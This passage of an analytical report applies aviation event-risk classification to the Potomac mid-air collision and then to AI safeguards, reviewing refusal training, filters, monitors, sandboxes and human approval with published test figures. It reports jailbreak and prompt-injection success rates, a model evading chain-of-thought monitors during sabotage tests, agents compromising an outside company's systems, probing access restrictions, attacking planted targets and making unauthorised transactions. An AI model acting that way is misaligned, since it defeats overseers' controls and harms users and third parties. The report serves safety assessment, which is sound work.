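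The airline study neither supports nor refutes ARMS here. Karanikas and Kaspers asked investigators for both an outcome and a risk level. If the investigators' judgments about barriers had largely cancelled out their differences over the outcome, they would have agreed well on the risk level. The study reports low to moderate agreement. However, the investigators may not have considered barriers at all when they chose the level, and in that case their differences over the outcome would not have cancelled out.

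Even if the differences between ratings cancelled out perfectly, that would correct only the number. The first and third analysts of the fuel spill would still disagree about which accident the airline should worry about, and so about what it should fix.

### What ICAO's panel concluded

The most official assessment of ERC came in January 2024 from ICAO's Safety Management Panel, an expert group that advises on safety methods. The panel rated ERC as less subjective than the older matrix, mainly because analysts don't have to estimate how likely the event was. Judging the remaining barriers is still subjective, but the panel considered it "far less subjective" than a typical matrix assessment if subject matter experts do it. It concluded that ERC gives useful and defensible ratings and that the gain in consistency justifies running a separate method for future risks.

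The panel offers no measurements to support this. ERC removes one vague question but replaces it with the question of how strong the barriers were, and analysts can disagree about that too. ARMS and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, both expert bodies with time to think, disagreed about collision alerts.

The weaknesses that the panel listed include the lack of a custodian and of any review since 2010. Without a custodian, nobody is responsible for collecting ratings from many airlines to find out how well analysts agree, or for publishing better weights if the old ones turn out to be wrong. At present each airline can only adjust its own matrix.

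Its other main criticism is that ERC rests on a linear model of accidents, which it calls "at odds with systems thinking". A linear model treats an accident as a sequence of events that each barrier either stops or doesn't. In systems thinking, accidents can come from the way people, equipment and rules interact, even when each part does what its designers intended. The collision near Washington, described below, is an example.

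### Adding up the numbers

ICAO's panel presents being able to add up ERC values as one of the method's strengths, because an airline can track the total to see whether the risk in its operation is rising or falling. Sorting events only requires worse events to have higher values, but adding the values up requires each one to be proportional to the event's expected loss, meaning the probability that it would have become an accident times the loss if it had.

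ERC's barrier scale is far too compressed for that, as the example of the cigarette end in the lavatory showed. In the catastrophic row, an event scores 2500 if only luck prevented the accident and 50 if effective barriers remained, a ratio of 50. If "effective" means two independent barriers that each fail one time in 100, the ratio should be 10,000, which is 200 times larger. A ratio of 50 would suit a single barrier that fails one time in 50.

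The table shows how this affects a total, using a hypothetical airline that records 1,000 well-protected events and 5 lucky escapes in a year, all in the catastrophic row. The example assumes that half of all lucky escapes would end in an accident if the same circumstances recurred. The table compares that year with one in which lucky escapes double, and one in which the only change is that crews report 50% more well-protected events.

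| | Base year | Lucky escapes double | More reports of well-protected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-protected events | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Lucky escapes | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| ERC total | 62,500 | 75,000 (+20%) | 87,500 (+40%) |
| Expected accidents if all these events recurred | 2.55 | 5.05 (+98%) | 2.58 (+1%) |

The ERC total goes up twice as much in the third column as in the second, although the danger nearly doubled in the second and hardly changed in the third. A manager who watched only the total would worry about the wrong year, and might be disappointed by a successful campaign to get crews to report more.

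The error is smaller if the barriers are dependent, but it remains. With the share of common causes assumed earlier for the flight-control tests, both barriers fail about one time in 925. Expected accidents then rise by 82% in the second column and 9% in the third, although the ERC totals suggest a decrease.

The choice of matrix can also decide which of two months looks worse. Suppose an airline has one near-overrun in March and fifteen fuel spills in April. On the ERC matrix, March scores 500 and April 315. On the simplified matrix in Nisula's slides, whose values rise by a factor of about three at each step, March scores 300 and April 450. Both matrices rate a near-overrun higher than a fuel spill, but the totals reverse because the steps differ in size.

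Totals are safer when the airline compares similar events, such as unstabilised approaches at one airport before and after a change in procedure, as long as crews report at a steady rate. Counting the events in each cell instead of adding up their values is safer still, and an airline can do this with the index values it already has. A count such as "five events at 2500, up from two" is harder to misread than a total of 62,500.

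### The general case against risk matrices

Risk matrices have these problems whether or not they include barriers. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst and their best-known critic, argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. He thought the results could be worse than random when the more severe risks are also less frequent.

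A risk matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten. One hazard kills 9 people at a time and occurs 0.09 times a year, so it causes 0.81 deaths a year. Another kills 1.1 people on average and occurs 0.11 times a year, so it causes 0.12. Both severities fall in the band from 1 to 10 deaths, but the second hazard's frequency falls in a higher band. The second hazard therefore gets the higher rating, although the first causes nearly seven times as many deaths.

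This example already uses the logarithmic bands that people often propose as an answer to Cox. These bands limit the errors, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for defence projects, notes that with bands of this width the risk can still vary by a factor of 100 within one cell. ERC's bands may be wider, since its catastrophic row has no upper limit and its "not effective" column includes both wide and narrow misses.

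Cox's warning about rare but severe risks should especially concern ERC users. Catastrophic accidents tend to have the most barriers against them, so many events will lie along the diagonals of the matrix, where the indices are nearly equal. ARMS relied on this near-equality when it argued that disagreements cancel out. But it also means the index separates those events poorly, and small choices about the weights determine their order.

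The UK Ministry of Defence still recommends matrices for an early, coarse sorting, so that the most significant issues get attention first. That is a fair defence of ERC too, since ARMS meant it as a first sorting. The Ministry also warns that matrices look at one issue at a time and don't show the overall risk, which ARMS tried to solve by adding up the indices. Another of its warnings is that an analyst can make a risk look smaller by splitting one accident into several, each apparently less likely. ERC analysts have little room to do this because they start from a real event, but the database counts an encounter twice if a pilot and a controller both report it, as may happen.

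The Ministry also warns that experts who know the layout of the matrix may, consciously or not, choose answers that attract less scrutiny from managers. ERC analysts surely know theirs, since a week of use is enough to learn that rating the remaining barriers "minimal" will turn a catastrophic event red and "limited" may not.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines flight operated by PSA Airlines and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The collision is a good test of whether ERC ratings warn of accidents, because there had been many near-misses in the same airspace and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, has examined them in detail.

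Homendy (2026) describes the sequence of events in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as chair of the NTSB. The flight was landing on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route down the river that passed below the approach to that runway. A helicopter at the recommended maximum of 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below a normal approach, and less if it was further west.

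About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The word "circling", which described the jet's approach to runway 33, did not come through on the helicopter's radio. The instructor pilot answered that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot who can see another aircraft responsible for keeping clear of it. The controller agreed. The jet was one of five airliners approaching from the south in the dark.

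About 20 seconds before the collision, after an automatic conflict alert, the controller again asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor pilot again said he had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. At about the same time, the jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic". Airlines train their crews not to manoeuvre on that announcement alone, and the system is designed not to issue climb or descend instructions when a landing aircraft is below 900 feet. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

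The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists several failures under probable cause. The first are those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route or the data, and had not acted on recommendations. The others are the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation "without consideration for the limitations of the see-and-avoid concept", the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about errors in their altimeters.

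### The record before the accident

Homendy lists several separate records of close encounters, most of which extend over years.

| Record | What it counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data for helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | Encounters at 1,000 feet or less | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| The same radar data | Encounters at 500 feet or less | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
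| The FAA's automatic risk detection system | Airplane and helicopter within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month |
| Receivers on the ground | Collision-avoidance instructions within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to their airlines | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

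These figures use different distances, so they can't be added together. But they show how few close approaches an airline learns about from its pilots, who filed about 18 reports a year while the automatic system recorded hundreds of close approaches every month. ERC analysts can only rate the events they hear about.

The absence of a collision was weak evidence of safety. After about 350 encounters within 500 feet and no collision, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 115 such encounters ends in a collision. At the NTSB's average of 5.6 encounters a month, the record could not rule out a collision about every 20 months. This calculation treats the encounters as alike and independent, which they weren't, but a more careful calculation would hardly have made the record reassuring.

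### Why nobody acted

The organisations that held the data were mostly not monitoring it. According to Homendy, the FAA had not used its radar data to track close encounters before the accident, and the national programme in which airlines and the FAA share safety data did not actively monitor the proximity data available to it. The Army did not take part in that programme and did not collect flight data from its helicopters. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports but could not see the radar data. A helicopter without a collision-avoidance system gets no alert when it triggers one in an airliner, so its crew might never learn that the two aircraft had been close. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning of such encounters.

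FAA reviewers looked at many of these events. Between June 2022 and May 2025 the automatic system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport. The FAA's air traffic organisation classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls in the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and concentrated on whether people had followed the rules, which allowed visual separation. An FAA manager conceded that reviewers might differ, because "their perception of what is the possibility of collision may be different". This is evidence from the people who did the rating about rater disagreement in the same task that ERC's second question involves.

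Staff in the airport's control tower did see the danger. They used incident reports to identify hotspots, including the place where the aircraft later collided, and proposed changes to the helicopter routes. The FAA's air traffic organisation resisted, and they achieved little. The FAA was also supposed to review the helicopter route charts every year, but it could not give the NTSB any documents showing that it had done so for Washington. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time.

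### What a barrier rating could have added

The NTSB did not apply ERC or ERCS to the earlier encounters, so the rest is this report's own analysis. Suppose an analyst had received a 2023 report of a helicopter passing 400 feet from a landing airliner at night, low over the river, after the helicopter's pilot had accepted visual separation. The most credible accident is a mid-air collision, so she would choose the catastrophic row. The column would depend on what she knew about the barriers.

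| Barrier | What she might assume | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude limit on the helicopter route | It keeps helicopters below the airliners | The FAA had not designed the routes to separate them |
| Controller | Watches both aircraft and steps in | High workload could weaken his awareness, and he expected the pilot to keep clear |
| Helicopter crew | See the airliner and avoid it | This was the main protection, and it was least reliable at night |
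| Airliner's collision-avoidance system | Tells the crew to climb or descend | It could not do so below 900 feet on approach |

An analyst who believed the middle column would have counted four barriers, judged them effective and rated the event 50, which is yellow. An analyst who knew the facts in the right-hand column would have rated it 502, which is red and requires immediate investigation. If the helicopter crew turned out to have been looking at a different aircraft, the rating would have been 2500.

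ERCS would have divided them in much the same way. Suppose the crew's awareness stopped the sequence, and luck and late recovery remained. If the analyst also counts the warning system as a remaining barrier, she rates the event S4, which is yellow and scores 50. If she knows that the system could not give an instruction at that height, she rates it S2, which is red and scores 5,000.

A barrier rating could have helped, because an analyst would have had to ask what would have prevented a collision if the helicopter crew had looked at the wrong lights. The FAA's reviewers asked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they could answer that without considering what would have prevented a collision. The limits of the collision-avoidance system were already known in 2023, so the analyst could have found them by checking, without hindsight.

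A barrier rating would also have corrected a bias in the alert data. The collision-avoidance system gives no instructions to landing aircraft below 900 feet, so a count of instructions misses encounters close to the runway. An analyst who ranked locations by how often airliners received instructions would have underrated the place where the system offered the least protection.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rating would have changed the outcome, though. The tower staff had already identified the hotspot, and the organisation that rejected their proposals might have rejected a red rating too. The FAA's reviewers could also have answered the second question as optimistically as they had judged the possibility of a collision. And a single accident can't show how many other places would have received just as many red ratings without having a collision. Finding that out would require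 rating encounters around many airports and following those airports for years.

The NTSB instead recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of such encounters, so that anyone can compare airports and follow trends. One reason to prefer this is that the FAA's own policy ranks judgement as the type of data with the largest margin of error. Measured distances would have made the problem around Washington hard to miss, but they would not have explained why a distance of 400 feet was more dangerous over the river than at an altitude of 5,000 feet, where the collision-avoidance system works fully.

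Analysts could combine the two approaches by judging the barriers once for each location and type of encounter, since rating 390 encounters a month by hand is impractical. For example, an analyst could establish that an airliner low on the approach to runway 33 gets no instruction to avoid a helicopter, and a computer could apply that to every encounter there. Nisula proposed something similar for bird strikes. Judging the barriers once would also reduce disagreement between raters, but a mistake would affect every encounter at that location.

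The linear model would remain a problem even with better data. The jet's crew were qualified, both aircraft were in working order, and the collision-avoidance system worked as designed. The barriers also influenced each other. The NTSB thinks the controller expected the helicopter to keep clear because its pilot had said he could see the jet, and that years of uneventful visual separation had made deviations harder for controllers to notice. Even if the pilot was mistaken, his report was likely to make the controller less alert. An analyst who listed the helicopter crew's lookout and the controller's monitoring as two separate barriers would have overestimated the protection.

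## What stands between an AI output and harm?

ERC needs a list of barriers fitted to its domain, as ICAO noted, and AI developers have no agreed one. But they describe their safeguards in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI uses the same idea as ARMS in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), writing that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place "barriers throughout that chain".

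### Answers and actions

The barriers depend on the kind of accident, so the analyst first has to decide which kind she is worried about. When an AI system gives somebody a text answer, any accident comes from what that person does with it. Instructions for growing a dangerous microbe hurt nobody until somebody follows them, which takes time, equipment and skill. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, so it can cause the accident itself. If it deletes a hospital's records, the harm is immediate.

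A text answer therefore leaves later barriers more time to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released in September, applies this reasoning to biological weapons. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it assumes an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

Some events fall between text answers and actions. If an agent writes an attack program, the analyst can treat it as a text answer as long as a person still has to decide to run it. If the agent can run the program itself, it is an action.

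### Seven layers

The table lists the safeguard layers in roughly the order in which a harmful request would meet them.

| Layer | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests and unauthorised actions | Disguised requests, and harmful ones that look innocent |
| 2. Input filter | Checks the user's prompt with a separate classifier | Harmless-looking parts of a harmful plan |
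| 3. Output filter | Checks the answer while the model generates it, and can block it | Harmful content that the classifier doesn't recognise |
| 4. Account or action monitoring | Looks for patterns across conversations, or watches what an agent does | Harm that happens before anyone intervenes |
| 5. Limits on tools and network access | Keep an agent away from systems it doesn't need | Gaps in the configuration |
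| 6. Human approval | Makes the agent ask a person before a consequential action | Actions the agent doesn't ask about, and careless approvals |
| 7. Outside defences | Suppliers who check orders, security teams, software updates, the police | Attacks that nobody has prepared for |

The order in which safeguards act helps an analyst decide which barriers remained, but it varies between systems. An input filter can stop a request before the model responds, in which case refusal training remains as a barrier. The European scheme's fixed list of eight barriers has the same problem. An analyst can avoid it by asking which layers had not yet acted in that incident.

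### Refusal training

OpenAI tests refusal training with the other layers switched off, so the scores are for this layer alone. One set of tests uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that a model should refuse. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship in July 2026.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
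| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI's attacking software wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the older model was bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned the answers.

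The same barrier can be strong against one user and weak against another. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of a broader set of severe biology prompts, but to only 10.3% of the prompts written as attacks. An analyst therefore can't judge how strong this barrier was just from knowing that the model usually refuses. She has to read the conversation and decide whether the user was attacking the model or merely asking.

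Figures from everyday use are even less useful. OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, but that rate is low partly because few people ask for harassment. For ERC, the analyst needs to know how often the barrier fails when somebody does ask.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports similar results for simple requests. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests made in a single message, 1.4 percentage points less than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. These are the easy cases because the user doesn't follow up.

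An agent also has to ignore instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimated that attackers given up to 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were alike and independent, a single attempt would succeed against Astra about 0.6% of the time. An analyst who considered only one attempt would therefore rate this layer as much more robust than one who considered all 15.

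### Filters on prompts and answers

OpenAI's filters for biology and cybersecurity work in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on either subject. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety rules, rates how dangerous the response is and blocks it if necessary. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity looks suspicious, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has finished. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a similar two-stage system at Anthropic.

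For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the share of high-risk cases that the filters flagged.

| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The filters missed about one in five cybersecurity cases overall, while ARMS assumed in its flight-controls example that each test would miss one error in 100. OpenAI chose hard cases for its test, including borderline ones, so the filters probably catch a larger share of blatant requests.

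The table also shows why an analyst should be careful about counting input and output filters as two barriers. If "overall" means that either check caught the case, the input filter adds less than one point to the figure for answers alone in cybersecurity, and about five points in biology.

A developer can catch more by blocking more, and these figures don't show how many harmless requests the filters stopped. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it works on its classifiers' accuracy, so it accepts that they will block some benign uses. A blocked output is therefore weak evidence that anything dangerous was about to happen. Some blocked outputs belong in ERC's bottom row, where no accident was possible.

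One of OpenAI's tests comes close to answering ERC's second question, since it measures the other safeguards after refusal training has failed. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. Under the best of these attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking switched off and 10.0% with the safeguards on, so the safeguards prevented about seven-eighths of the solutions. OpenAI then strengthened the system until the same attack achieved nothing.

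That last result applies to one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private firms that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it says it addressed.

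SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. OpenAI's score for Astra on severe biology prompts, without the filters, is 99.8%. A system with more barriers should score higher, so the two organisations must be using different prompts, and probably different ideas of what a model should refuse. An analyst who uses a published failure rate should check what the tester counted as a failure.

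### Monitoring accounts and actions

OpenAI also looks for patterns across a user's conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, after which OpenAI may restrict or ban it. This can stop someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions across many conversations, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time might miss. But OpenAI warns that users can also split such work across accounts and products, and it calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool. It doesn't give a detection rate.

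For agents, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. It runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance, and OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. The delay may matter little if data is being stolen slowly, but stopping an agent after it deletes a database does not restore the data. An analyst should therefore count the monitor as a remaining barrier only if it could have acted in time.

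What the monitor can do also depends on how the customer reaches the model. In ChatGPT, it can pause a task and ask the user to review it. For some requests through OpenAI's API, it can send the customer an alert but cannot stop the conversation automatically, so the alert is a barrier only if somebody is there to read it.

The monitor also relies on the model to write down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that it saw this mostly when it had asked for evasion, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, this barrier got weaker even though the model improved in most other respects.

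### Limits on tools and network access

Developers run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which programs and networks they can reach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a failure of these limits in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. After testing its safeguards retrospectively, OpenAI believes that those in its products at the time would have prevented the attack, which implies that not all of them were in force during the test. The barrier model for a laboratory's internal tests then has fewer barriers than the one for its products, even when the AI model is the same.

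OpenAI has since tightened network isolation and now tests its sandbox boundaries automatically and continuously. It has published figures on how often agents push against a limit, but no failure rate for the boundaries.

In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around obstacles such as access errors and policy restrictions in 64% of cases, and Astra did so in 19%. In another, OpenAI planted targets around very difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack those targets instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this test covered only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

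These measures help estimate how often an agent will try to get out of the sandbox, which SIRA would call the frequency of the triggering event. An ERC rating depends instead on how well the sandbox holds when an agent does try. A better-behaved model makes incidents rarer without making the sandbox stronger. If Astra did try to get out, the analyst should rate the sandbox as it was at the time.

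### Human approval

OpenAI trains its models to ask the user before certain actions, such as making a purchase or sending an important message. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for asking before financial transactions, 0.99 before high-stakes messages and 0.93 before other actions that need confirmation. For Astra, OpenAI built realistic but deliberately tricky workplace tasks and ran them with and without written instructions on when to ask. The table shows how often the agents did something they shouldn't have.

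| | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | Astra, without | Astra, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The instructions cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol to about a fifth but did not reduce data leaks by Astra. A single rating for "human approval" would hide this difference, so the analyst has to judge how well approval works against the particular accident she is considering.

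All of these figures show whether the agent asks or avoids the harm, but not whether a real person answers its question sensibly. An employee who has approved 50 harmless requests in a morning may not read the next one. Aviation has the same problem with collision alerts.

This layer hardly exists for text answers, because the person who would approve the answer is the one who asked for it. The nearest substitute is to vet users beforehand, as OpenAI does before giving access to its most sensitive abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

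### Defences outside the developer's control

After a harmful answer has reached the user, only the world's ordinary defences are left. A supplier's checks on orders for dangerous materials are a barrier, because they were put there as protection. OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon is a lack of laboratory skill, especially skill learned by doing. That lack of skill is part of the remaining margin, like the scarce ignition sources around the fuel spill, but it isn't a barrier because nobody put it there as protection.

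This margin shrinks as models improve. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, Astra scored 55.8%, while OpenAI puts the 80th percentile of human experts at about 31%. On a test about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41.4%, below the experts' 54%. Both tests are written, and answering questions is easier than carrying out an experiment. But an analyst who counted the user's inability to fix a problem as a barrier in 2023 should reconsider before doing so now.

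Computer defences can also become weaker barriers as models improve. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company's defences might have been an effective barrier against an earlier model's output but only a limited one against Astra's. Defenders can use the models too, and OpenAI gives some of them early access so that they can repair flaws first. This protects only the systems already repaired by the time of the event.

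### One model with different barriers

Two customers using the same model may have different barriers. Anthropic released one set of model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI does something similar with Daybreak Blue, its access programme for security work. Astra normally completes 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a program which shows that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completes 92%. OpenAI also moves accounts it considers risky to a version that refuses more.

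An analyst would therefore have to record the model, the product, the customer's level of access and the connected tools. Otherwise, she might count a filter as a full barrier when OpenAI had loosened it for that customer.

### How incident schemes treat the remaining safeguards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, set out the most widely used terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (quoted by beSpacific). An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident (quoted by techUK, a British trade association). The OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds the terms serious incident, disaster and serious hazard.

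A harmful output that a filter blocked would be a hazard at most. Like ERC's first question, the word "plausibly" concerns whether harm could have followed, but the definition has no equivalent of ERC's second question. Its wording would let an analyst decide either that harm wasn't plausible because five safeguards remained or that it was plausible because the output was dangerous.

The class is also very broad. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and one of its entries, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is about a product release. The explanation for including it cites the model's ability to hack as a direct cybersecurity risk. So the monitor could put a product launch and a dangerous answer that one filter caught under the same heading.

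OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers a shared reporting format with 29 criteria. According to OECD, these should help policymakers understand incidents, identify high-risk systems and evaluate harm. The criteria standardise the description of an event, which an analyst would need before rating it, but they do not measure how close the event came to an accident.

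The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful models, focus on harm that has already occurred. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

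| Scheme | What qualifies | Could a blocked output qualify? | Do the remaining safeguards matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Actual harm | No | No |
| OECD, AI hazard | Harm could plausibly follow | Yes | Only if the analyst reads them into "plausibly" |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Actual serious harm | No | No |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Actual harm, or deception that subverts controls | Only in a case of deception | No |
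| Annex 13, serious incident in aviation | A credible accident with limited defences | Yes, by analogy | Yes |

Of the AI schemes, SB 53 comes closest to considering barriers, but its fourth kind of incident concerns a safeguard that the model attacked. An incident in which a model deceived one monitor could qualify even if five other safeguards would have stopped the model. That may be sensible for a regulator, because deception could defeat the other safeguards too, but the classification doesn't show how close the event came to harm.

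Proposals for better reporting consider events without harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near-miss reporting, along with mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and ways to learn from reports. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a standard set of contents for mandatory reports. A list of the safeguards that remained would fit in that set and take the developer little work, since it already knows which safeguards it had switched on.

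Nobody seems to have published a full scale that rates AI events by the safeguards that remained. The closest is a rating for jailbreaks. OpenAI assesses how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities, and is working with industry partners on a common rating system. This approach rates the failure of one or more safeguards, regardless of how many others remain. A severe jailbreak could therefore rate higher than a mild one that lets an agent empty a bank account, even if a user tried the severe one on an account with no tools and account monitoring caught it the same day.

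## How would the method rate an output stopped by one last filter against one stopped by several layers?

If the blocked answer could have led to a catastrophe, ERC rates it 502 or 102 when one last filter stopped it, and 50 when several good layers were still in place. The invented cases below show where these numbers come from.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in disguised terms, how to grow and spread a dangerous microbe. A safeguard stops the answer, and the user gives up. The analyst judges that the most credible accident is an outbreak that kills at least three people, which belongs in the catastrophic row. She first counts only the developer's own safeguards.

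| Layer | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Missed the request | Stopped the request | Flagged the request |
| Refusal training | Failed: the model wrote the answer | Untested | Failed: the model wrote the answer |
| Output filter | Blocked the answer | Untested | Flagged the answer |
| Account review | Not used in this product | Untested | Flagged the conversation |
| ERC column | Minimal or limited | Effective | Effective |
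| ERC index | 502 or 102 | 50 | 50 |

In case C, the developer holds back every suspicious answer until all its checks have finished, so several layers can flag the same one.

### Case A: one last filter

The input filter and the refusal training had already let the request through, so the analyst counts only the output filter. The closest of ARMS's examples is the last-moment ground-proximity warning in the "minimal" column. Unlike that warning, which depends on a crew reacting in time, the filter blocks the text by itself, so its rating depends on how reliable it is.

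OpenAI's published test of GPT-5.6 gives some idea. The output filter flagged 89.7% of the high-risk biology answers, so it missed about one in ten. But the analyst needs to know how often it misses an answer *when the input filter has already missed the prompt*. The input filter flagged 87.7% of cases, and OpenAI's overall figure is 94.8%. If "overall" means that at least one of the filters flagged the case, then

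probability that the output filter misses, given that the input filter missed = (1 − 0.948) / (1 − 0.877) ≈ 0.42

So the output filter is about four times as likely to fail in case A as its headline figure suggests. In cybersecurity, the same calculation gives 0.194 / 0.251, or about 77%. The filters would do better on ordinary requests than on OpenAI's hard test cases, but a request that has got past both the model and the input filter is probably a hard case too.

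With figures like these, I would choose "minimal" and rate the event 502. To justify "limited" and 102, the developer would need evidence that the output filter works on requests that have got past the other layers. About 300 successes in a row on such requests would show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 100. A single filter could be rated "effective" if it failed only once in 10,000 times, but showing that would take about 30,000 successes in a row.

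### Case B: untested layers behind the filter

In case B, the input filter stopped the request before it reached the model. No barrier failed, and three more remained after the one that worked. ARMS describes the "effective" column as typically involving several good barriers, so the event would normally score 50.

The word "good" matters because nobody can tell from the event alone whether the other three would have worked. In OpenAI's tests of attacks on high-risk biology, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. Case B therefore looks very different depending on the model behind the filter. The table multiplies the chance that both filters miss a request (5.2%) by the chance that the model fails to refuse it. It leaves out account review, for which OpenAI gives no detection rate.

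| Case | What would have had to fail | Chance of failure | ERC index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The output filter, after the input filter had missed | About 1 in 2 | 502 |
| B with GPT-5.6 Sol | Both filters and refusal training | About 1 in 20 | 102 |
| B with GPT-6 Astra | Both filters and refusal training | About 1 in 700 | 50 |

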